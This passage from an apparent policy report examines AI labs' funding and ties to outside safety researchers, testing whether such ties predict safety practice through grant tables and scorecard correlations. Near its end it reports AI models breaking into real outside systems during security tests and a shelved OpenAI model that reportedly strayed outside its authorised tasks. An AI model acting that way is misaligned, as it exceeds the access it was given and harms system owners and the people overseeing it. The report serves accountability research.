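| Cash grant | Payments per recipient per year | The recipient can spend it on anything the grant allows |
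| Credits | Amount used, at list price | They cost the lab less than their face value |
| Pooled fund | The lab's own contribution | Other donors supply the rest |
| Evaluation contract | Fees, and their share of the tester's income | The lab is buying a service |
| Gift from a lab's foundation | Payments for safety research only | Most of the giving may have other purposes |
| Gift from founders or staff | The gift and the donor's link to the lab | It reflects a person's choice, not the lab's |

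Credits are the easiest form of support to overstate. Suppose a lab offers $1,000 of credits to each of 200 researchers and announces $200,000. If the researchers use 60% of the credits, the lab has provided $120,000 at list price. If running the models costs half the list price, the lab has spent $60,000. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the lab's model-training service. Labs sometimes provide credits through another organisation's programme. For example, OpenAI supplies API access for a safety research programme run by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

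Foundations linked to labs fund many things besides safety research. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's nonprofit is now called, gave $50 million to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). That is about ten times the Superalignment payments of 2024, and it went to community services, the arts and local journalism. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has committed over $35 million since 2023 to think tanks and universities, for work on topics including jobs, energy, national competitiveness, security and governance (Johnson, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, 2026). Very little of this money funds safety research in the sense that matters here, so a coder has to check the grants one at a time.

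Some cases are borderline. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. This counts if the analyst's definition of safety research includes harm to users, and the analyst should use the same definition for the lab's papers.

Evaluation contracts should never be included in a total of gifts. When Google DeepMind pays testers for their time, it gets a service that it would otherwise have to provide itself. The fees matter mainly for judging how much the testers depend on the lab.

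### Pooled funds

Several of the best-known funds pool money from multiple donors, so their full totals can't be credited to any single lab. For example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, announced the AI Safety Fund jointly with philanthropic donors in October 2023. Those donors include the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies.

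Neither the announcement nor the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund shows how much each donor gave, but OpenAI's tax return lists a $1 million payment for the fund in 2024. Unless OpenAI also paid in another year or through the company, it gave at most a tenth of the "$10 million+". An observer who credited each of the four companies with $10 million would count the fund as $40 million.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the first in April 2024, for new ways to evaluate models, but did not give a total. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, whom the Frontier Model Forum named in December 2025, about a year after the calls for proposals. One of them is SecureBio, an outside tester. OpenAI made no statement to the Future of Life Institute about SecureBio's financial ties, but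 because SecureBio received a grant, its funding field for OpenAI should be "yes, through a shared fund", like those of Apollo and FAR.AI.

The Alignment Project's money is easier to divide by funder. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, and the UK government confirms the sterling figure. That is about a fifth of the whole fund, which exceeds £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers, but without amounts. It says the fund chose 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. The coder can record 60 links between grantees and the fund, and one payment from OpenAI to the fund, but it would be wrong to credit OpenAI with 60 ties.

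The money for the June 2026 call on multi-agent safety is the hardest to divide by funder. Google DeepMind names five organisations behind the "up to $10M", including Google.org, but doesn't give their individual shares. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, grants last one or two years and decisions were due in autumn 2026.

| Date | Flow | Announced | Confirmed | Can one lab take credit? |
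|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Over $10M | $1M from OpenAI in 2024 | Shared by four companies and several philanthropic donors; only OpenAI's $1M can be credited |
| Dec 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M | $4.93M paid in 2024 | Shared with Eric Schmidt, split not published |
| Apr 2024 | AI Safety Fund, first round | No total | Round announced | No, shared |
| 2024 | OpenAI to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | None | $333,333 paid | Yes |
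| Dec 2025 | AI Safety Fund, second round | Over $5M | 11 named grantees | No, shared |
| Feb 2026 | Alignment Project | $7.5M from OpenAI, of over £27M | Commitment confirmed by both sides | Yes, for the $7.5M only |
| June 2026 | Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10M | Offer only | No, shared by five organisations |
| Aug 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab credits | Up to $50,000 per project | Offer only | Yes, as credits |
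| Ongoing | OpenAI researcher credits | Up to $1,000 per person | Offer only | Yes, as credits |

The first row already includes the two rounds, so adding all three would count the same money twice. The table excludes Google DeepMind's unconfirmed yearly fund.

### The spending ratio

Comparing labs by the total amount they pay independent safety researchers favours rich labs. It is better to divide each lab's payments to these researchers in a year by its research and development spending in the same year.

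For OpenAI in 2024, the numerator is $6.26 million, the sum of the Superalignment grants, the payment to the AI Safety Fund and the grant to the Center for AI Safety listed in the tax return. The denominator is less certain because OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development that year, which makes the ratio about 0.125%. Including researchers' pay in the denominator would lower the ratio.

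The answer depends on how the analyst treats the doubtful items, but it stays low.

| Assumption for 2024 | Paid to outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All Superalignment payments were OpenAI's money | $6.26M | 0.13% |
| Half of them were Schmidt's money | $3.80M | 0.08% |
| OpenAI also gave $15M in credits and company grants, all for safety | $21.26M | 0.43% |

The third row is a deliberately high estimate. It counts all of OpenAI's 2023 figure for grants and credits as safety funding and assumes the same amount for 2024.

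Any figure for 2026 is a rougher estimate. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would spend $13.4 billion in 2026, and the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would be 0.06% of the total. Other grants this year would raise that percentage, and faster spending, which is likely, would lower it.

OpenAI's ratio fell from 0.13% to 0.06% because its research spending grew faster than its outside funding. The commitment for 2026 is still larger than the payments in 2024. The ratio alone doesn't show this increase, so an analyst should publish the numerator and denominator with it. The ratio measures only outside funding, so a lab that spends heavily on its own safety teams can also have a low ratio.

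The public record of pooled funds omits contributions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it provides no numerator for either lab. An observer could ask each lab for its total cash payments to independent safety researchers last year, and record any refusal to answer.

The numerator could soon change a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported on a $1 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in late 2025. One of the foundation's first three programmes, on "AI resilience", could include safety research. But the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Given that record, the ratio should include none of the pledge until the foundation or its grantees report payments for safety research.

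### How free the recipients are

Two grants of $500,000 can leave researchers with very different amounts of freedom. The difference comes mostly from who picks the grantees, who may stop a publication, and whether renewal depends on the lab.

| Flow | Who picks | Publication | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI ran the applications | Not stated | Fellowships last one year |
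| AI Safety Fund, first round | Meridian, an outside administrator, which approached grantees itself | Results to be public | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Unclear, because the administrator changed | Not stated | Remaining money is for narrow, urgent projects |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI | Not stated | No similar programme likely in 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety call | Unclear; Schmidt Sciences runs operations | Not stated | Grants last one or two years |

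A code of "not stated" is not evidence that the funder can veto publication, and most university contracts probably protect the right to publish. The grant agreement would show whether a veto exists, and a coder can ask a grantee for the relevant clause. A funder can make the terms public, as in the child-safety network, whose teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

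A funder can also limit research before anyone has a result to publish. The AI Safety Fund's first round was open only to projects on deployed models, which excluded work on unreleased models, the ones outsiders find hardest to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a stricter case, a social media research collaboration between Meta and academics. The lead academics could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". So the second question should cover designs and topics as well as finished papers.

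The coder should record when the grant ends and who decides on renewal. Renewal can be uncertain even when a government runs the programme, as with the Alignment Project. In February 2026, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round was due later that year. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A grantee whose project ends next year may have to look for money elsewhere, possibly from a lab.

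### What funding does to recipients

There is little direct evidence on safety researchers, so most of what is known comes from other fields. The closest study of nonprofits is *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues. They matched grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. Shortly after receiving a grant, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, and its comments were closer in wording to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. When grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

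This is worrying for AI policy, because legislators also consult safety nonprofits about AI laws. But the study can't show that money changed anyone's mind. A company may give to charities that already agree with it, and the grant may only pay for the time to write a comment. Either way, the regulator is misled if it thinks the nonprofit has no ties to the company. The finding also applies less directly to AI safety, because many of the charities in the study had no expertise in the rules concerned, while safety researchers have a professional reputation to protect on the subject. An analyst could repeat the design by comparing what lab grantees and other nonprofits write about AI bills before and after the grants, though with a few dozen grantees, only a large effect would be detectable.

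The best numbers on how sponsorship relates to research results come from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. At that rate, if 60 of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap, so checking each study for obvious faults would not have revealed the bias.

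A drug trial tests whether the sponsor's product works, and the sponsor wants it to. Some safety research is similar, such as a test of whether a lab's safeguards stop misuse, and there the medical figures are a reasonable warning. But much safety research is different. A researcher who shows that models deceive their users has produced an impressive paper, and the lab that funded her may be pleased with it, as Anthropic presumably was with Greenblatt's. Bias in that kind of work could even favour alarming results, so the 1.34 figure should not be used in any formula for discounting safety papers.

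Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) is closer to AI. It examines the funding and work history of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a large majority of them had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them, which makes it hard to find a comparison group without such ties. But the measure treats a small award from ten years ago like a current salary, and four wealthy departments near the centre of the industry are not typical. The study also didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. Casper and colleagues use it to argue that companies facing regulation are shaping the evidence about that regulation. This is plausible, but a count of ties can't establish it.

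Money can bias a field even if no recipient changes what they write. In what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection," a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it, and those researchers then publish more and advance faster in their careers. Their example is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies backed scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective.

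A lab can lower the share of papers that report faults through its choice of whom to fund. Suppose 50 researchers use methods that find a fault in 20% of studies, and another 50 use methods that find one in 60%. If each writes one paper, 40% of the papers report a fault. Suppose the lab then funds 40 researchers from the first group and 10 from the second, and each funded researcher writes five papers instead of one. The first group now writes 210 papers and the second writes 90, so the share reporting a fault falls to 32%. This happens even though every paper is honest, and without the lab blocking any of them. The only protection is to have someone other than the lab choose the grantees.

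### Lab money as evidence and as a conflict

More lab money may show commitment while making its recipients' findings less reliable. The loss is greater when they report no fault than when they report one. Suppose, using invented rates, that a lab's safeguard has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. An unfunded evaluator reports a fault in 80% of cases where there is one and in 10% where there isn't. A funded evaluator is more reluctant to report faults, and the corresponding rates are 50% and 5%.

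| | Unfunded evaluator | Funded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault after a critical report | 89% | 91% |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 18% | 34% |

With these rates, criticism from the funded evaluator is slightly more convincing than criticism from the unfunded one, but a clean report is much less reassuring. So an observer should discount lab grantees' praise and silence, but not their criticism.

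Pooled funds are meant to reduce the pressure. If four labs contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the researcher loses at most a quarter of the grant. This helps someone who criticises one lab, but not someone who argues that all four should slow down, because all four have a reason to object. Pooling also makes the money a weaker sign of any one lab's commitment, since nobody outside can see who paid what. Publishing each donor's contribution would solve that problem without giving the donors more influence.

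An independent administrator can keep labs from choosing who gets their money, but the arrangement can end. The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund until the institute announced in June 2025, twenty months after the fund began, that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over. The companies that pay for the fund also founded the Forum. Nothing suggests that the Forum has chosen grantees badly, and its second round included evaluators who look for faults in its members' models. But a coder should change the entry for "who picks" as of June 2025. A government administrator such as UK AISI is probably more durable. OpenAI states that its money did not influence the Alignment Project's selection process, which is easy to believe because AISI had already vetted the proposals that the money helped to fund.

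Fixed multi-year grants ease the pressure on researchers to please a lab so that it renews their funding. A lab that pays for five years upfront can't withhold money over a critical paper in the second year. The pressure returns as the grant runs out, which happens soon with the one- and two-year grants in the multi-agent call.

Researchers could also refuse lab money and rely on philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which worked on the Hugging Face investigation, has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on their valuations.

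She is right about the link, but it works differently from a grant by a lab. The donor, not the lab, decides who gets the money, and one critical report is unlikely to move a share price enough to affect its author's funding. The larger danger is that funding would shrink across the whole field if the labs' value collapsed. Donors can reduce that risk by selling their shares and setting the money aside. In the dataset, these donors' gifts count towards a recipient's dependence on the industry but are not credited to the lab.

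The size of a grant is a poor signal by Spence's test, which also makes the dilemma less serious. Giving up control over who gets the money and what they publish is a better signal, because a careless lab has more to lose by doing so. The terms that protect the researchers therefore also make the grant evidence about the lab.

This holds only if the research could embarrass the funder. The Alignment Project supports work in fields far from products, such as complexity theory and cryptography. That work may be very valuable, but OpenAI risks little by letting others choose the projects. A smaller grant with the same freedom would be better evidence of OpenAI's safety culture if it went to people who test the company's current models.

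## Comparing labs and testing the measures against their safety practice

Counts of papers, placements and grants are useful to an outsider only if labs with more ties also behave more safely. Two public scorecards rated the same labs on both ties and safety practice, so a rough test is possible. The match between ties and practice ranges from nearly perfect to almost nonexistent, depending mostly on who rated the labs' practice and whether that rating already included ties.

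### How two scorecards use ties

AI Lab Watch, which its author last updated in September 2025, scored seven companies in seven categories. The category "boosting safety research" made up 14% of the total score. Labs earned credit for doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and for helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep model access. A lab could therefore score well in this category with papers written only by its own staff.

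The category had a weight of 14% but made up a larger share of some labs' totals, because most labs scored close to zero on nearly everything else. In the scores of 13 July 2025, it supplied about 9.5 of Anthropic's 27 points and 3.9 of Meta's 4.6. Without it, Meta would fall from fourth place to below xAI. Because the total score includes ties, testing ties against it would partly compare them with themselves, so an analyst has to use the other categories.

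Zach Stein-Perlman explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he ran the site alone, and he called its scores and weights "largely judgment calls". He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman still thought the numbers were much better than nothing, which is fair for someone browsing the site, but a correlation uses only the numbers and not the information behind them.

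"Supporting External Safety Research" is one of 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and one of four in its existential safety domain. Reviewers from a panel of seven give each lab one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, support for external research would make up about 4% of the overall grade. But they could also ignore it or base the whole domain grade on it, so its weight could be anywhere from 0 to 17%.

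The two scorecards also share evidence, because the institute's list of each lab's safety papers extends one that Stein-Perlman compiled. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### A strong correlation in 2025

Risk assessment is the natural outcome to test in the 2025 scores. It had the largest weight (27%) and covers whether a lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A rank correlation compares the order of labs on two lists. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the lists are unrelated. Labs with equal scores each get the average of their ranks.

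| Lab | Boosting research | Rank | Risk assessment | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 1 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 56% | 2 | 29% | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 37% | 3 | 32% | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 28% | 4 | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 15% | 5 | 1% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 6 | 0% | 7 | 1 |
| xAI | 0% | 7 | 1% | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For *n* labs the usual formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which gives 1 − 48/336, or 0.86. Adjusting for the three-way tie lowers it to 0.85.

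Nearly all of this correlation comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI being the top three on both lists. If two lists agreed on which three labs belong at the top but were otherwise in random order, their rank correlation would still average 0.75. Below the top three, the risk-assessment scores are 1%, 1%, 1% and 0%, so they contain almost no information about whether Meta's ties mean more than xAI's lack of them.

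The other categories show the same split between leaders and the rest, and they disagree about the leaders.

| Category | Rank correlation with boosting research | Order of the three leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse prevention | 0.87 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Risk assessment | 0.85 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Scheming risk prevention | 0.76 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |
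| Preparation for extreme security | 0.76 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Planning | 0.67 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Sharing information on risk | 0.52 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

The "Boosting research" category puts the three leading labs in the order Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, but none of the other six categories gives the same order. So even if the scores are right, they can't show which of the three is the most careful, which is usually what people want to know.

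It is also unclear how much of the "boosting" score reflects ties. The Future of Life Institute counted 38 relevant safety papers from Anthropic, 33 from Google DeepMind, 23 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta, all published from 2023 to 2025. The labs rank in the same order on the boosting score. Because that score is a single percentage, readers can't tell whether Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI comes from its papers or from its larger number of mentors at MATS.

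Scores that did not come from Stein-Perlman give a much weaker result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored the written safety frameworks of five labs in the same month. The rank correlations with boosting research are 0.30 for identifying risks, −0.56 for analysing them and 0.50 for governance. Meta ranked fourth of the five on boosting research but first on two of the three framework scores. These scores do not support the 0.85 correlation, but five labs are too few to show that ties and good frameworks are unrelated, and the scores assess documents rather than conduct.

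Framework scores can also change quickly. In the July 2025 sheets, xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, the level of risk it would accept. By December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* put every company below 25% on defining one. xAI had published a new framework in August, so the drop may reflect the new text, stricter scoring or both.

### Nine labs in 2026, with and without open weights

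The 2026 index covers more labs and separates the evidence on ties from the labs' own papers. The table summarises the Future of Life Institute's findings. The last column comes from a different indicator in the same report, on whether users can remove a model's safeguards.

| Lab | Mentoring | Funding | Access for chosen outsiders | Public model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fellows, MATS | Credits | A few testing partners | None listed |
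| OpenAI | MATS | Grant money, credits | Trusted assessors | Non-frontier models |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | A yearly fund (unconfirmed) | Possible for the fund's recipients | Non-frontier models |
| Meta | None found | None found | Testers of its Muse Spark model | Earlier models |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found | One old model |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | None found | Frontier models |
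| Z.ai | None found | None found | None found | Frontier model |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found | None found | None found | Non-frontier models |
| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | Frontier models |

The institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral with deep access because they publish their models' weights. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which let outsiders study how the model's behaviour develops.

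However, the report is inconsistent about weights. Alibaba gets credit for its Qwen models even though the same report lists the weights of its frontier model as protected. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also released models other than their current best, but get no credit for them under this indicator. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed an old Grok model as access for xAI. By 2026 xAI's entry was "none identified", although the old model's weights were still public.

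The same release can also count against a lab. In the domain on current harms, the institute warns that anyone with the full weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says that this approach penalises open models, and that independent scrutiny of them is a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe. Mistral has a point about scrutiny, but public weights don't link a lab to any particular researcher, so they don't count as a tie here.

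The next table counts how many of the three kinds of support (mentoring, funding and access) each lab provides, taking the institute's evidence at face value. The second column of counts also includes public weights as access wherever the institute did. The third treats any public weights, however old, as a fourth kind of support. Analysts who disagree about how to treat public weights can compare the columns to see what difference it makes.

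| Lab | Weights ignored | Weights credited as the institute does | Any weights as a fourth kind | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 3 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 | C+ |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 2 | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 1 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 1 | 1 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 1 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 1 | F |
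| Rank correlation with the grade | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.94 | |

Under the first rule, Meta is alone in fourth place. Under the second, it shares fourth place with four labs that neither mentor nor fund anyone, and xAI is last. Under the third, Anthropic drops from joint first to third because it has released no weights. A rule based on how much an outsider can do with a lab's newest model would change the order even more and would put DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral at the top.

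### Why the 2026 grades are a poor test

The correlation is 0.95, even higher than in 2025, and it only falls to 0.92 when Google DeepMind's unconfirmed fund and the access attached to it are removed. The labs at the bottom fit less well. xAI had no ties and got a D−, while the four labs whose only support for outsiders was public weights all got an F. xAI had at least published some tests of dangerous capabilities, which had nothing to do with ties.

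The larger problem is that the risk-assessment grade itself rewards ties, so a lab with many outside testers gets a better grade partly because it has them. Three of the domain's six indicators cover independent review of a lab's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults. The grading scale given to reviewers also mentions outside review at almost every level, from "independent review" for an A to "no external review" for a D.

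The existential-safety grade is an even worse outcome measure because the tie indicator is one of its four components. According to the institute, the three leading labs scored above the rest in that domain "only because" of their research records and their support for external researchers. If ties predicted this grade, that would only show that the reviewers had taken the evidence on ties into account.

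Some of the index's raw data avoids both problems. The institute also reports results from four sets of safety benchmarks, standard tests of how models behave, and the reviewers did not produce those numbers. Meta has no results, which leaves eight labs. These are the rank correlations with the count that ignores public weights.

| Outcome for eight labs | Rank correlation with ties |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' risk-assessment grade | 0.93 |
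| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | 0.51 |
| HELM Safety | 0.45 |
| TrustLLM | 0.35 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.17 |

Alibaba has no ties and the highest score on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford that includes resistance to jailbreaks. Z.ai has the highest score on AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. The correlation of 0.45 also depends on leaving one test out of Google DeepMind's HELM Safety average. Its listed score on that test is zero, perhaps because the test failed to run, and including the zero would cut the correlation to 0.17.

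Ties may still be useful despite these results. A benchmark measures how a finished model answers questions, and a lab can train a model to refuse bad requests without having a process for delaying a dangerous release. One reviewer called passing such tests "basic functionality". Still, the correlation falls by almost half or more when the outcome contains no ties and comes from someone other than the panel.

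Labs with more ties to outside researchers don't always have better individual safety practices. OpenAI named more outside testers than most labs did, but told the institute that these testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. Meta, which had fewer ties overall, said its outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal use. Meta's timing was better for addressing the risks of what models do inside a lab before release.

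### What else could produce the pattern

Nine labs would be a small sample even with perfect measurements. If an analyst found a correlation of 0.5 among nine labs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.87. The labs also aren't independent data points, since they hire from each other, copy each other's policies and face many of the same laws.

Resources are an obvious common cause, because a lab needs money and staff both to test models thoroughly and to fund outsiders. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft and Meta are far richer than Anthropic and both scored 1% on risk assessment in 2025. Having the most capable models may matter more. Those models need more testing, and outside researchers most want to study them, so a leading lab gets more offers of help whatever its culture.

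The raters are a second common cause. One person scored every category of AI Lab Watch. The institute used a larger panel, but it showed every panellist the evidence for all six domains, so someone grading risk assessment could have read about fellowships and grants first. A good impression of a lab in one domain can then raise its grade in another. This may explain why governance grades correlate with ties at 0.93, even though the governance domain covers company structure and whistleblowing and has no indicator for ties. Perhaps labs with many ties do treat whistleblowers better, but reviewers found that several labs' records fell short of their policies. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed or whether each one ranked the labs the same way in every domain.

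Axios notes that several panellists are known for serious concern about advanced AI. Their concern probably lowers all the labs' grades more than it changes the labs' order, so it matters less for a rank correlation.

Disclosure may be the most serious problem because it affects the measures of both ties and practice. Suppose two labs each have eight ties and run eight kinds of safety test, but one publishes everything and the other publishes only a quarter of each. A scorecard would record eight ties and eight tests for the first lab, and two of each for the second. Ties would then seem to predict testing perfectly, even though the labs behave identically. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. The four companies that did not answer its survey all got a D− or an F for risk assessment, but Z.ai answered and still got an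 F.

How to score a lab that discloses little depends on what the score is for. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck points out that if assessors give a secretive lab their best guess, a lab with something to hide does better by hiding it, but if they give it a bad score, the score no longer means what it appears to mean. He recalls that AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the scorecard less credible. A bad score for silence is reasonable in a public ranking meant to put pressure on labs. In a test of whether ties to independent researchers predict safety practice, it creates the correlation the test is meant to detect, so the entry should be "unknown".

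One error has the opposite effect. The institute's evidence on Anthropic's support for outsiders omits work METR had already done with the company. Random omissions like this usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

### Ties grew while pledges weakened

Comparing a lab with its own past removes some of these problems, because its founders, its owner and much of its wealth stay the same. The clearest recent change in labs' promises concerns pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges.

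| Lab | Change in the pledge | Ties, July 2025 to June 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A promise to pause on its own became conditional on its lead over competitors | More, mainly through METR | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards | More funding and mentoring | C+ to C |
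| Google DeepMind | "Would" pause became "may", and then the promise disappeared | Little confirmed change | C to C |
| Meta | "Stop" became "Develop with mitigations" | New outside testers, but no public weights for its newest model | D to D+ |

Anthropic is the most striking case of a mismatch between ties and safety practice. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In the version in force by April 2026, it promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's work with METR grew. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older list, names Ryan Greenblatt as the only outsider with deep access to Anthropic's models. An observer who relied on ties would have concluded that Anthropic was becoming more serious about safety just as it withdrew its best-known safety promise.

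That is evidence against using ties to predict whether a lab will keep its promises, but it isn't decisive. All four labs moved in the same direction, so there is no similar lab that kept its pledge to compare them with. The only other lab with its own framework, xAI, had no ties, and the institute doesn't list it among the labs that retreated. But it is a weak comparison, because reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", which left little to weaken. The remaining four labs had no framework to retreat from.

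OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, before most of the new ties in the table, so those ties could not have predicted the change. Competition could explain the weaker pledges, and new laws could explain the added ties. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report how much third parties were involved in testing a new model. A lab could therefore add testers, or just start naming the ones it already had, without any change in culture.

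People also disagree about whether a weaker pledge means worse practice. Anthropic argues that pausing regardless of what its competitors do could be counterproductive. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the institute's panel, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The useful evidence would be a release that the old rule would have blocked and the new rule allowed. Until someone documents one, a coder should record only that a commitment was broken or weakened, not that a release was unsafe.

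### A shelved model and a set of incidents

Some events later in 2026 fit the hopeful view of ties better. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Dropping a flagship release is about as clear an example of safety practice as an outsider is likely to see, and it came a few weeks after OpenAI had hosted METR and Redwood.

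It is unclear how much ties to independent researchers influenced this decision. OpenAI's own tests led to it, and the company was under public pressure over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because it reportedly strayed outside the tasks it was authorised to do, which customers would not want. Other labs may have shelved models without telling anyone. To use such decisions as an outcome, an analyst would need to know how many models failed a lab's tests as well as how many it delayed. A lab that delays its only failed model has a better record than a lab that delays two out of six.

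Another difficulty is that the public record may not show whether a lab has invited outside investigators. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four agent incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Disclosing this was good practice, but inviting METR to investigate would be better evidence of safety culture, because METR might reach a harsher conclusion than the company did. In July, METR had published a guide to the questions such an investigation should cover, the access it might need and how to share the findings. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no investigation of these incidents, but the list is incomplete, so a coder should enter "unknown" until Anthropic or METR publishes the terms or the findings.

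An outside investigation after an accident is both a tie and a response to the accident. If an analyst counts it as both, ties will automatically predict good responses. The analyst has to decide how to count it before seeing which option gives the better result. It is probably best to count the invitation to investigate as a tie and what the lab did about the findings as the outcome.

### Designing a better study

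A better study would publish a short list of outcomes before anyone collects data on them. None of the outcomes should include a lab's ties to independent safety researchers, and each should come from records that two people would read the same way.

| Outcome | Where to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab published its safety test results by the day of each major release | Release dates and system cards | Some laws now require this, so labs may hardly differ |
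| The lab kept, weakened or dropped each written commitment | Archived versions of its framework | A lab that promised nothing can't fail |
| The lab fixed a reported fault within 90 days | Confirmation by the person who reported it | Labs that let nobody look have few reports |
| The lab complied with its own framework | Audits under Illinois law | A vague framework is easy to comply with |

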